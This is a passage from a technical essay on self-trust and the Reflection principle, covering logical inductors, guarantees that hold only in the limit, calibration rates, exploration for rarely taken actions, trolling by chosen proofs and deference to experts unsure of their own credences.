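| Condition | The later credence is exactly r | The later price is above a smoothed threshold | Reflection |
| Scope | Each proposition by itself | An efficiently computable sequence | Reflection |
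| Timing | Every time, exactly | In the limit, approximately | Reflection |
| Source of the change | In its standard defence, new evidence | New proofs and further thinking | Logical inductors for thinking, Reflection for observation |
| Knowledge of one's own beliefs | Assumed | Learned, except very near the limits of a range | Logical inductors |

The difference between an exact value and a threshold is smaller than it looks, because the theorem with weights also allows a narrow band with smoothed edges, such as prices from 79 to 81 cents. The later price is inside the band wherever the weight is positive, so the inductor's estimate of φₙ under this condition must also be between 79 and 81 cents, up to a vanishing error. The band can be made as narrow as one likes, but the theorem does not extend to an exact value. Reflection does, which makes it logically stronger here, but the self-referential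 sentence shows that agreement at exact values should not be required in every case.

Reflection has an advantage over the theorems in scope and timing, because it applies to a single belief on a single day. Under reflection, Nora should be 80 percent sure today that her roof needs replacing, on the supposition that she will be 80 percent sure of it tomorrow. The theorems don't guarantee anything about one sentence on one day. Repeating the same sentence every day makes a sequence, but the sentence's price converges, so the theorems then describe the inductor's trust mostly when the price has nearly stopped changing.

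The theorems are more informative than Reflection about changes of mind that come from thinking. Reflection formally applies however a person reaches her later credence, but the coherent person it describes is already certain of every mathematical truth, so she has nothing to learn by calculating a digit of pi. A logical inductor has a great deal to learn this way, and the theorems show how much it should trust the result. However, they treat its later price as the output of a known kind of program, fed by a computable process of deduction. Unlike Reflection, they don't directly cover a belief that depends on what a roofer finds.

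The theorems also assume less about self-knowledge. Briggs and van Fraassen assumed that the reasoner has it, and Rescorla objected to betting arguments that take it for granted. In logical induction, the reasoner's beliefs about her prices are also prices, so traders can profit if she keeps misjudging her prices by more than a small margin.

Traders also act on the later beliefs, which affects whether the trust is deserved. Someone who expects Persi to convince her completely is right to distrust her later certainty, because nothing will stop her from being overconfident. But if a logical inductor kept pricing sentences at nearly $1 when 5 percent of them were false, a trader could profit by selling them. Provided the deductive process eventually settled every sentence, the trader could gain an average of about 5 cents per sale while limiting how many sales it had open at once. A logical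 inductor can't be exploited this way forever, so it has to correct its later prices as well as learn to agree with them in advance.

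## Guarantees in the limit and guarantees by a given date

A logical inductor can make a detectable mistake for a very long time, but not forever. According to the self-trust theorems, its errors shrink to zero, but none of the theorems gives a date by which they will be small. Someone deciding today whether to rely on a reasoner's beliefs needs to know what the theorems imply about today.

### What "in a timely manner" means

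Garrabrant and colleagues often describe a logical inductor as learning a pattern "in a timely manner", and they define the phrase exactly. Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ and an efficiently computable sequence of probabilities pₙ. The inductor assigns these probabilities in a timely manner if, for every error size ε above zero, there is a day N such that

|Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ| < ε for every day n after N

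The inductor can price theorems accurately long before they are proved. Suppose that every φₙ is a theorem, and the first takes one day to prove, the second 10 days, the third 100, and so on. If N is 1,000 for an error of one cent, the inductor will price the 1,001st sentence above 99 cents on day 1,001, although its proof won't be finished until day 10^1000.

But the definition puts no limit on N. It could be 10^100, in which case the inductor might misprice the nth sentence on day n for every n up to 10^100. Requiring a faster pace doesn't help, because although a logical inductor also learns to price the sentences at two a day, or to price the n²th sentence by day n, it could start doing each of these just as late.

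The self-trust theorems have the same form. In No Expected Net Update, the error is the gap between today's price and today's estimate of the later price. For any sequence of sentences, there is a day after which this gap stays below one cent, but the theorem gives no way to find that day.

### Ruining the beliefs of day 23

The criterion requires little of the prices on any one day. A theorem called Closure under Finite Perturbations shows that if two sequences of prices differ on only finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after the price of every sentence on day 23 is set to zero.

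On that day, a trader can buy "the digit is odd" and "the digit is not odd" for nothing and be sure of a dollar. The average claim still holds, because the inductor's estimate of tomorrow's price is also zero. Someone who wanted to break self-trust could instead price φ at 10 cents and the contract on tomorrow's price of φ at 90 cents. The theorem allows this too, even on each of the first billion days.

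To see why, suppose a trader exploits the ruined prices. A second trader can then exploit the original prices by storing the ruined ones, using them wherever the first trader's strategy depends on day 23, and placing the same orders from day 24 on. The two traders' winnings differ only by what they made or lost in the first 23 days. That difference is fixed, so if the first trader's winnings are unlimited, the second trader's are too.

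Damage that recurs forever, however, can let a trader make unlimited profits. If the price of every sentence were zero on every billionth day, a trader could buy one share of "1 + 1 = 2" on each of those days and gain a dollar each time without risk.

The algorithm also recovers if it continues from the ruined prices. Its price-setting step limits the trading firm's gain on day n to at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever the earlier prices were. The firm keeps its finite winnings from day 23 and gains less than a dollar on all other days combined. A person who conditionalizes cannot recover this way, because conditionalization never raises a credence from zero. So the criterion permits groundless certainty for a while, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, but does not let it last forever.

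### Why there is no general timetable

It would be natural to hope that someone could calculate the missing dates with more effort. For one basic kind of learning, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this is impossible. Every logical inductor's price for a provable sentence φ eventually stays above 1 − ε. Suppose a program could calculate, for any φ and ε, a day f(φ, ε) by which this will have happened if φ is provable. Anyone could then find out whether a sentence is provable by running two searches side by side:

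- Look for a proof of φ.
- Look for a whole number b and a day later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b.

If φ is provable, only the first search succeeds. If φ isn't provable, a logical inductor's price for it converges to a value below $1, so the second search succeeds. So one of the searches always ends with the right answer. But no program can decide provability for a theory strong enough to describe computations, so no program can compute f.

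This result concerns the price of single sentences, and it covers all provable sentences at once. It doesn't rule out calculating the starting day for self-trust for some particular sequences. Garrabrant and colleagues don't calculate that day for any sequence, and they leave the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence as an open problem.

### A ceiling on one trader's winnings

Their algorithm gives more than the criterion demands, because its accounts have definite totals. The trading firm gains less than $1 in every world. It holds a fraction 2^(−k−b) of the copy of trader k that has a budget of b dollars, and it can lose at most $2 on all its other holdings. If that copy wins W dollars, then

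2^(−k−b) × W − 2 < 1

so W is less than 3 × 2^(k+b). The copy starts trading on day k, and it makes the same trades as the original trader from then on if the original's possible losses always stay below b dollars. So the trader's winnings from day k have a ceiling. Garrabrant and colleagues don't state this figure, but it follows from their construction by arithmetic.

A trader can bet on drift with the two contracts described earlier, one on a quantity and one on the inductor's later estimate of it. If the trader holds one pair of contracts at a time and earns at least ε on every trade, it can only ever complete at most C/ε trades, where C is the ceiling. For example, if C is $1,000 and ε is 5 cents, the limit is 20,000 trades.

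When f(n) = n + 1, each trade closes the next day, so the trader can bet on every drift of this size once it has started. Such drifts can therefore occur on at most about 1 percent of the first two million days. This is a guarantee by a given date, but it limits only the proportion of days with drifts and doesn't rule out a drift on any particular day. The last of the 20,000 drifts could come on day 20,000 or on day 10^100.

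The guarantee is much weaker for more distant beliefs. If f(n) = 2n, a trade opened on day 1 closes on day 2, the next closes on day 4, and the next on day 8. The trader completes only 19 trades in the first million days and can't complete 20,000 before day 2^20,000, a number with 6,021 digits. Until then, the ceiling allows the inductor to drift every day.

A trader can do better by reinvesting. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that they designed the traders in their proof sketches to make the proofs easier, and that a clever trader could exploit the market faster. Suppose this trader starts with a dollar and always buys as many pairs of contracts as it has dollars. Each pair can lose at most 95 cents before it closes, so the trader can't go bankrupt, and its money grows by 5 percent with every trade. It would pass a $1,000 ceiling on its 142nd trade, so the inductor can offer it at most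 141 such trades.

The ceiling depends heavily on the trader's place in the algorithm's list. If the list starts with the shortest programs, a 100-bit program may be at around place 2^100. The firm ignores it until a day whose number has 31 digits, and its ceiling after that is too high to be useful in practice. But the order of the list is arbitrary, so a designer who worried about one kind of drift could put the trader that bets on that drift at the top. With a budget of $1, its ceiling would be 3 × 2², or $12, which allows 240 five-cent trades without reinvestment and 52 with it. The ceiling doubles for every trader that moves down a place to make room.

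All these counts assume that the trader makes its 5 cents each time. It does so only if the prices of its two contracts meet on the closing day, and the inductor learns to make them meet only in the limit. If they don't meet, the trader may gain less or even lose money, and other traders have to correct the mismatch first. The counts also leave out the algorithm's running time, which Garrabrant and colleagues call "abysmal".

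### Calibration by a fixed date

Research on online forecasting offers guarantees that hold by a given date. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as she predicts. For example, it should rain on about 80 percent of the days for which she announced an 80 percent chance. Her calibration error is the average gap between forecast and frequency across groups of days with the same forecast, with each group weighted by its share of the days.

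If a person's later credences are calibrated, about 80 percent of the propositions in which she comes to have credence 0.8 are true. So if she knows only that she will have credence 0.8 in some proposition, 0.8 is a sensible credence to have in it now, in line with Reflection. The credences of someone who meets Persi the magician every day are not calibrated. She is right 95 percent of the time when she is certain of heads, and equally often when she is certain of tails, so her calibration error is 0.05.

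No deterministic forecasting rule guarantees calibration against an opponent who knows the rule, because he can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent. Self-referential sentences create a similar problem for a logical inductor. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can still achieve calibration by choosing her forecasts partly at random, provided that the opponent must settle the weather before he sees the day's draw. Randomness prevents the opponent from reacting to exactly which side of a threshold the forecast falls on, as continuity does for logical inductors.

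A short proof due to Sergiu Hart also gives the rate. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, which may itself involve chance. Each day she works out the probability of rain from that strategy and the days so far, then rounds it to the nearest multiple of 1/M. Over T days, her expected calibration error is at most

1/(2M) + ½ × √((M + 1)/T)

The first term is the rounding error, and the second comes from random variation in the weather, which matters more when she divides her days among many groups. The forecaster doesn't actually know the opponent's strategy, but the game is finite and zero-sum, so the minimax theorem implies that she has a single randomised strategy that achieves the same bound against every opponent.

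The bound is about 0.10 after 1,000 days with M = 10, and about 0.01 after a million days with M = 100. Persi's daily listener has an error of 0.05, and with M = 20 the bound falls below that after 9,000 days. A forecaster who uses this method may be as badly calibrated as the listener in the first few years, but after 9,000 days her expected error is smaller.

The bound on the average error shrinks like T^(−1/3). No one improved on that exponent until 2024, when *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, by Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, gave a slightly faster rate. The paper also proves that no method can make the average error shrink faster than about T^(−0.46).

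A regret bound instead limits how much worse the forecaster can do than the best of a list of rivals. Suppose she mixes the forecasts of 1,024 programs, starting with equal weights and conditionalizing on each outcome. Her mixture gives any sequence of weather at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the best program gave it. Suppose also that each day's penalty is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Then her total penalty is at most 10 more than the best program's after any number of days. However, if the best program forecasts poorly, the bound allows her to forecast poorly too, and she has to run all 1,024 programs.

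These methods need prompt feedback, which a reasoner about mathematics often can't get. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a cluster are all true if a certain remote digit of pi is even, and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't calculate the digits should price every sentence at 50 cents. If the cluster of 1,000 turns out true, at least 90 percent of the first 1,111 sentences are true. If the next 10,000 are false, at most 10 percent of the first 11,111 are true. The reasoner's record looks bad on both dates, although her prices were right. A weather forecaster would see the first result in each cluster and adjust, but here the answers may come long after the whole cluster has passed.

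Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's average error on a suitable group of sentences goes to zero if a polynomial-time program can decide each sentence before the next price is due. Without such feedback, and if the frequency of true sentences never converges, they prove only that the average error keeps returning close to zero. Neither result gives a date by which the error will be small.

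### Estimates that can't foresee their own errors

Another approach requires exact self-trust at every stage of an argument, rather than in the limit. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, consider a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a formal "heuristic argument" about it, which need not be a proof, and estimates the expression's value. Their guiding principle is that the algorithm shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

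They call one form of this principle iterated estimation. Write G(Y | π) for the estimate of Y given the argument π. Then for any further argument π′,

G( G(Y | π, π′) | π ) = G(Y | π)

For example, about 7 percent of whole numbers near a million are prime. Someone who knows only that a number is about this size should estimate its chance of being prime at 7 percent. If she then checks whether it is odd, her estimate will rise to about 14 percent if it is and fall to zero if it isn't, which averages to 7 percent. Here the average claim applies to the next step of an argument instead of to a later day.

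A second property, error orthogonality, is more demanding. The estimator must expect its later error to average zero even when multiplied by another of its later estimates. Van Fraassen's derivation of Reflection similarly multiplied the later error by a weight that picked out one later credence.

If an estimator had both properties, its self-trust would be exact from the first day. But Christiano and colleagues propose them as standards and don't give a general algorithm that meets them. Because it can be hard to tell whether a given estimator meets them, they also consider requiring zero average error over a distribution of expressions. They find obstacles to achieving this in two estimation problems.

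*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gives a definite limit on the number of revisions when two parties, such as a person and a model, take turns stating and revising their predictions. It assumes a form of calibration that takes account of the conversation so far, which is a much weaker condition than full coherence. The main argument uses the same arithmetic as the accuracy result for logical inductors. If a revised prediction y is calibrated even among cases with the same earlier prediction x, then revising lowers the average squared error by the average of (y − x)². The squared error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below zero, so if every revision moves the prediction by at least 0.1, there can be at most 100 revisions, plus an allowance for imperfect calibration. This limit applies to the average over many conversations, so a single conversation may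 take longer.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach from prices to choices, but its guarantees also hold only in the limit. It describes an agent that faces one decision after another and may be unable to calculate the consequences of its options. In place of traders, it uses efficiently computable hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the limit, and it must keep testing hypotheses that promise more than it expects to get. An agent could choose badly for any finite time and still meet this standard.

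### Whether a limit can justify trust today

A guarantee that holds only in the limit implies nothing about what a reasoner believes today. Any finite record of prices, however foolish, could be the beginning of a logical inductor, because replacing a logical inductor's early prices with that record leaves it a logical inductor. The reasoner also can't wait until the guarantee begins to hold and then start trusting herself, because she has no general way to tell whether it has.

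Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical, and compare it with Solomonoff's theory of induction, an ideal method of prediction that no computer can carry out. Practical methods still borrow the idea from Solomonoff's theory of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity. Garrabrant and colleagues hope designers will find it easier to build reliable systems if they can relate their shortcuts to an ideal known to behave well.

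A limit result can also support criticism. If someone knows that her beliefs about a certain kind of question drift upwards, that a simple program could detect the drift, and that she will never correct it, she doesn't need a date to know that she is falling short. The theorem shows that the fault is avoidable, because some computable reasoner doesn't have it. It is harder to use the theorem to support confidence. An engineer who finds no detectable drift in a system's estimates over 10,000 trials has some reason to trust the next estimate, but that reason comes from the record and what she knows about how the system works, and she would have it without any theorem about the limit.

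The upper bound is more useful to Nora because it limits how often a drift can occur by a given day. But it applies only if she uses this particular algorithm, with the right trader near the front of its list, and asks a long series of similar questions. Nora has one roof and one visit from a roofer, and her case could be one of the exceptions even if the guarantee allows only 52.

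## Rare conditions and selected evidence

Even on a day when the errors in the self-trust theorems are small, they can matter a great deal if the condition in question is unlikely. Under Self-Trust, a contract on φ together with the condition that its later price is above p must cost at least p times as much as a second contract on the condition alone, less an error ε. Dividing by the condition's probability q turns these prices into a credence in φ given the condition, but it divides the error as well. Leaving aside the smoothing of the threshold,

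credence in φ, given that its later price is above p ≥ p − ε/q

Suppose p is 0.95, the error is 0.01, and there is a 2 percent chance that the later price of φ will be above 95 cents. The bound is then 0.95 − 0.01/0.02, or 0.45. The inductor could therefore assign φ a probability below one half, conditional on that later price being above 95 cents.

| Probability of the condition | Lowest credence the bound allows |
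| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 |
| 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0 |

This large mistake in a credence lets a trader make only a little money. With a conditional credence of 0.45, the first contract costs 0.9 cents and 0.95 of the second costs 1.9 cents, so a trader who buys the first and sells 0.95 of the second gains a cent. If this happened every day, the cents would add up and the trader would exploit the inductor.

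But the condition may become less likely over time. If its probability on day n is 1/n², the trader gains only 0.5/n² dollars that day from a conditional credence that is 0.5 too low, and its gains over all days total about 82 cents. Buying more pairs of contracts doesn't help, because each pair could lose nearly 95 cents in a plausible world where the condition holds and φ is false. So this trader can't exploit the inductor, even if the inductor's conditional credence is 0.5 too low every day. If the probability is 1/n instead, and each trade closes by the next day, the trader has about $7.20 after a million days and its gains grow without limit.

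### Actions an agent almost never takes

Rare conditions are a practical problem for an agent that chooses by estimating how well things will go if it takes each action. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* describes an agent of this kind, which chooses both an action and the program that will make its next choice. The post tries to prove that such an agent will keep handing over to programs that choose in the same way. One of the proof's assumptions is conditional future-trust. If U is the utility the agent will get and φ is a statement such as "I take action x", the assumption is that

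E_now( E_later(U) | φ ) = E_now( U | φ )

In other words, the estimate the agent expects to make later, supposing φ, equals its present estimate supposing φ.

The post calls this assumption "emphatically false in general". For example, suppose the agent will never see how a coin landed. Let φ be the statement that it landed heads, and let U be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The right-hand side is 1, but the left-hand side is 1/2, because the later self still won't know how the coin landed. The assumption is more plausible if the later self will be certain of φ exactly when φ is true, as an agent normally is about an action it has just taken.

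In that special case, a logical inductor has an approximate version of conditional future-trust. The theorem No Expected Net Update under Conditionals allows the weight to be the later price of φ, which will be near $1 if φ is true and near zero if it isn't. But the theorem again compares products, so the conditional estimates can differ by as much as ε/q, where q is now the probability that the agent takes the action. An error of 0.01 can become 0.02 for an action the agent takes half the time, and 1, the whole range of a utility between 0 and 1, for an action it takes one time in a hundred.

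Suppose an agent's usual action is worth 0.6 and an alternative is worth 0.9, but the agent estimates the alternative at 0.4. It declines the alternative every day and gets 0.3 less than it could each time. A trader who knows the true value can buy a conditional ticket on the alternative for 40 cents, but the agent never takes that action, so the trader only gets the 40 cents back. The logical induction criterion limits what traders can win, and here they win nothing, so it does not rule out the agent's mistake.

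The low estimate can also perpetuate itself. In the cosmic ray problem, an agent believes it would take a certain unusual action only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore expects the action to go badly, never takes it, and never finds out that it would have gone well.

The usual remedy is exploration, or occasionally taking each action at random. *Probabilistic Tiling* notes that the good properties of logical inductors carry over to conditional estimates only if the action's probabilities sum to infinity over time. Exploring with probability 1/n on day n is enough, but 1/n² is not, just as for the trader above. But exploration breaks the proof, which relies on the later agent always choosing the action it rates highest. The proof also uses exact equalities that a logical inductor satisfies only in the limit.

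### Moving a credence with true proofs

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Abram Demski showed that if a reasoner updates her beliefs by reading proofs, whoever chooses the proofs can push her credence in an undecided sentence up and down forever without telling her anything false. He calls this trolling.

Suppose a mathematician has a credence of 0.5 in a conjecture x. The troll finds a theorem y that she hasn't recognised as a theorem, and her opinions about the two are:

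| | y is true | y is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x is true | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x is false | 0.25 | 0.25 |

He then shows her a proof that x implies y. She conditionalizes on this, ruling out the case where x is true and y is false. Her credence in x falls to 0.25/0.75, or 1/3, so the odds on x go from 1:1 to 1:2. Because y is a theorem, every sentence implies it, so the proof had no bearing on x. But to her, it showed that x has a doubtful consequence. Demski's real example is the axiom of choice, which some people trust less once they learn that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size.

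After ten such proofs, her odds on x are 1:1,024. The troll can then raise her credence by using the same method on the negation of x, and 20 more proofs bring the odds to 1,024:1. If x can be neither proved nor refuted, he can keep raising and lowering her credence forever. If x is a theorem, he can hold her credence near zero until someone shows her a proof of x.

The troll never runs out of suitable theorems. Suppose that, given x, the mathematician's credence were above 1/2 in every theorem and at most 1/2 in every refutable sentence. Then the program that computes her credences could separate theorems from refutable sentences while giving an answer for every sentence. Logicians have proved that no program can do this. So, given x, either some theorem has a credence of at most 1/2, or some refutable sentence has a credence above 1/2 and the troll can use its negation. The argument assumes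 only that her credences are computable, respect "and", "or" and "not", and don't give zero to any theorem.

This version, in which she conditions on the theorem itself, is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant. She can still be trolled in Demski's own version, where she conditions on the fact that the sentence is provable. The troll also doesn't need theorems that halve the odds. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, a 2016 follow-up, points out that a troll with less computing power can use proofs that each lower the odds by less. If each proof cuts the odds by a tenth, 22 proofs cut them to about a tenth of their original value.

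### What the mathematician leaves out

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, describes a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He says only true things, such as that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. A buyer who simply adds up these facts will end up believing whatever he wants her to, because she ignores the further evidence that he chose to mention them.

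The mathematician makes the same mistake. Conditionalization requires her to condition on everything she learns, and she has left out the fact that the troll picked this proof. Suppose she knows that he will show her a proof of "x implies y" if the implication is true, and otherwise say nothing. She gives the implication a 0.75 chance of being true. If he says nothing, she should conclude that x is true and y is false, so her credence in x should rise to 1. The average of her possible later credences is then 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1, or 0.5, as the average claim requires. If she would ignore his silence and stay at 0.5, the average is 0.375. She can foresee this drift, and a bettor who sells her a ticket on x for 50 cents and buys it back later gains 12.5 cents on average by her own credences.

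Demski reports a similar suggestion from a discussion at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If the mathematician expects the troll to produce evidence against x whether or not x is true, the troll's proofs needn't change her credence in x unless they are surprisingly strong. Demski hadn't found a good way to model this. He was less worried about trolls than about reasoners who mislead themselves. A mathematician who distrusts x may search mainly for implausible consequences of x, and every proof she finds will lower her credence further.

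Demski still saw a reason to use conditionalization, the simple rule. It makes a reasoner respond to each new proof in the way her earlier self would have endorsed. A reasoner who used another rule would, by her own standards, want to become one who conditionalizes, even though this would make her easier to troll. He later had doubts about this argument, and in *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (2016) he called the formal model behind it "highly questionable".

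If the troll keeps moving the mathematician's credence between 0.3 and 0.7, a bounded trader can exploit her by buying low and selling high, without knowing about the troll or understanding the proofs. A reasoner who conditions naively on chosen proofs is therefore not a logical inductor.

### The untrollable mathematician

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) describes a reasoner, found by Sam Eisenstat, who conditionalizes and can't be trolled in this way. The reasoner starts with a fixed probability distribution μ that gives every sentence some positive chance. She assumes that nature draws sentences from μ one at a time and announces them, skipping any that would contradict the earlier ones by the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". When she sees a proof of a sentence, she conditions both on the sentence being true and on nature having announced it next.

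Until something settles x, the chance that x will be the next announcement is at least μ(x), so her credence in x can't fall below μ(x). By the same reasoning, it can't rise above 1 − μ(not-x). If μ(x) and μ(not-x) are both 0.01, the troll can't push her credence outside the range from 0.01 to 0.99, however many proofs he shows her.

Her credences also converge, and their limits depend only on which sentences she is eventually shown, not on their order. Roughly, this is because if we keep drawing from μ until x or its denial comes up, we will almost certainly stop before reaching any unsettled sentence outside some large finite set. The sentences in that set can be logically related in only finitely many ways, so the announcements eventually reveal nothing new about how they are related, and later proofs hardly affect her credence in x.

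This protection is weak for most sentences. The chances in μ add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a chance of 0.01 or more. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn explanation of the result, objected that for any margin, however small, the probabilities of all but finitely many sentences can still swing across nearly the whole range. The swings must eventually die down, but the troll can cause a great many first.

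Eisenstat's reasoner also never suspects the troll. Her defence is a fixed assumption that each announcement is an ordinary draw from μ, and she keeps it even when it is plainly false, such as after a thousand proofs chosen to discredit x. She checks only the simplest kind of consistency, but *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018) extends the method to other constraints that a program can check quickly.

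Because μ is fixed, Eisenstat's reasoner doesn't learn from patterns either. Suppose every program on a list eventually halts, but each runs for a very long time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can write out the list quickly, a logical inductor learns to expect, by day n, that the nth program will halt, however long it runs. Eisenstat's reasoner can see a thousand of these programs halt and learn nothing about the next. If μ treats "this program halts" and its denial alike, and no announcement so far has mentioned that program, her credence will be 1/2. So although she withstands the troll, a bounded trader who notices the pattern can exploit her. It can buy a ticket on each program for 50 cents and collect a dollar when the proof that the program halts appears, while limiting how many tickets it holds at once.

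### Logical inductors and chosen proofs

The logical induction algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues needs only the proofs published so far, so it works with any deductive process, even one run by a troll who reads yesterday's prices before deciding what to publish today. The price of each sentence still converges. But with a logical inductor, unlike with Eisenstat's reasoner, the order of the proofs may affect the limiting price of an unsettled sentence.

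The criterion allows the troll to make the price swing any finite number of times before it converges. If the algorithm's designer lists the trader that bets on swings first, the $12 ceiling on that trader's winnings allows only about 30 swings between 30 and 70 cents, but they can occur at any time. The troll can also push the price of a true sentence down to 5 cents and leave it there for a billion days. A trader who buys one share gains 95 cents when the sentence is proved, which does not violate the criterion.

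If the troll does this to one sentence after another, however, he creates a pattern. Suppose he keeps pushing new sentences from 50 cents to 33, and half of them turn out to be true. A trader who buys at 33 cents gains 17 cents a share on average, and can exploit the inductor if the sentences are settled soon enough to keep its open bets limited. The inductor must therefore learn to discount the troll's proofs. It doesn't need a theory of his motives to do this, because the traders who bet against his influence grow richer and move the price.

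The troll can do more by withholding proofs altogether. *Logical Induction Incomplete* points out that some properties of a logical inductor depend on the theorem prover eventually producing every consequence of the axioms. If the troll never publishes anything that settles a certain theorem, the theorem's price still converges, but possibly to 20 cents. A trader who buys at that price never gets paid, because there is always a plausible world in which the theorem is false.

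The withheld facts could include the inductor's own prices. The trades used to prove the self-trust theorems pay off because the deductive process eventually proves what those prices were. If the troll withheld every such proof, the inductor could misjudge its present and later beliefs indefinitely, and no trader could profit from the mistake.

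## Trusting an expert who may doubt itself

People can be unsure of their own credences too, and this causes trouble for Reflection even when the later opinion is a good one.

Suppose Nora is 50 percent confident today that her cellar pipe leaks. Tomorrow she will listen to it. If it leaks, a faint hiss will leave her 90 percent confident of a leak, and if it doesn't, she will be 20 percent confident of one. She knows all this today, but she can't tell exactly what her own credences are, so tomorrow she won't know whether she is at 90 or 20 percent.

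| | Credence in a leak tomorrow | Credence in a leak today, given that later credence | What Reflection requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipe leaks | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Pipe is sound | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Her credence tomorrow will be 0.9 only if the pipe leaks. Her credence today in a leak, on the supposition that tomorrow's will be 0.9, must therefore be 1 under the probability axioms but 0.9 under Reflection. She can't satisfy both, even though tomorrow's credence will be closer to the truth than today's whether or not the pipe leaks.

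The numbers come from *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021), which uses "expert" for anything whose opinions a person might defer to, such as a forecaster, her evidence or her later self. The paper calls an expert modest if the expert is uncertain what its own credences are.

Reflection rules out every modest expert, meaning one that is unsure of its own credences. *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle* (Elga 2013) gives a short proof, taking the expert to be the credences that are ideally rational in a person's situation. Let P′ be a set of credences the expert might have. On the supposition that the expert's credences are P′, a coherent person is certain that they are P′. Reflection requires her to agree with P′ on that supposition, so P′ must also be certain that the expert's credences are P′. The same holds for every set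 she considers possible, so she must be sure that the expert knows its own credences.

Elga thinks this is too much to require even of a perfect reasoner. He imagines that ground control warns a pilot, Bill, of a 99 percent chance that his air will soon be low on oxygen. Low oxygen would make Bill's credences slightly irrational without his noticing. His air stays normal and he keeps reasoning perfectly, but he would be overconfident if he were sure of that.

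### Telling the expert what it doesn't know

Elga compares the possible sets of credences to a panel on which one member is the true expert. Suppose Sherlock is on the panel and isn't sure that he is the one. If you suppose that he is, you have information he lacks, so you shouldn't copy his credences as they stand. You should adopt the ones he would have if he learned it too:

Cr₀(A | the expert's credences are P′) = P′(A | the expert's credences are P′)

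This removes the contradiction in Nora's case. If tomorrow's Nora learned that her own credence was 0.9, she would infer with certainty that the pipe leaks, just as today's Nora does on the same supposition.

The amended principle also deals with Elga's clock, which has no markings and a minute hand that jumps from one minute to the next. If the clock reads 12:17, a viewer should be 99 percent confident that the time is within a minute of 12:17, with her confidence split about evenly among 12:16, 12:17 and 12:18. If it reads 12:18, she should split her confidence among 12:17, 12:18 and 12:19, which makes her only about two-thirds confident of the same claim. A viewer who is 99 percent confident must therefore think her confidence is probably too high and certainly not too low. Learning that she had been overconfident would give her no reason to doubt the claim, even though she sounds like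 someone who admits to wishful thinking and does nothing about it. Two-thirds is the right credence only if the clock reads 12:16 or 12:18, and the claim is true in both cases.

*Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* objects that ideal agents make only random errors, never systematic ones, so the clock doesn't threaten the original principle. Even if this is right, Elga's proof doesn't depend on the clock.

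A more serious problem is that the amended principle is too weak. Suppose listening misleads Nora, so that she will be 20 percent confident of a leak if the pipe leaks and 80 percent confident if it is sound. She still satisfies the principle, because a later self who learned her own credence could again work out the truth. But she won't learn her credence, and given a choice of sides in an even-money bet, she will always pick the losing one.

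The average claim does no better. Her credence today is 0.5, and her expected later credence is also 0.5 when listening misleads her, but 0.55 when it helps her. So the claim holds for the later self who is always wrong and fails for the one who is always nearer the truth.

### Free information

What Nora wants from tomorrow's opinions is that they should help her decide. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative expected value for someone who will conditionalize on it and will know what she has learned. For each possible result, the option that looks best given the result is at least as good, by her present conditional estimates, as the option she would choose now. Averaging over the results keeps the inequality:

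Σ Cr₀(e) × max E₀(O | e) ≥ max E₀(O)

Here e runs over the possible results, E₀ is her present estimate, and each maximum is over the options O.

Nora's pressure test has a 0.25 chance of raising her credence in a leak from 0.3 to 0.9 and a 0.75 chance of lowering it to 0.1. A repair costs $200, and an untreated leak does $500 of damage. Without the test, she leaves the pipe alone, at an expected cost of $150. With the test, she makes the repair if the pressure drops and otherwise leaves the pipe alone, at an expected cost of $50. Her expected cost with the test is 0.25 × $200 + 0.75 × $50, or $87.50, so the test is worth $62.50 to her.

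Good's theorem leads to a defence of Reflection that doesn't need a Dutch book. If Nora is sure she will know her own credences tomorrow, she satisfies Reflection exactly when she would be happy to leave every possible decision until then, a result that Dorst and colleagues credit to Skyrms and Huttegger. Suppose someone will offer her a ticket on her roof tomorrow for 70 cents. If the roofer has talked her into 80 percent confidence by then, she will buy it. Today she thinks the ticket would be worth only 60 cents in that case, so she would rather decide now, even if nobody is sure to win money from her.

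On this approach, Reflection identifies which changes of belief count as genuine learning. It doesn't require Nora to trust the roofer, since she can say that his visit will teach her nothing. For this reason, Huttegger's defence is more convincing than van Fraassen's, but it establishes less.

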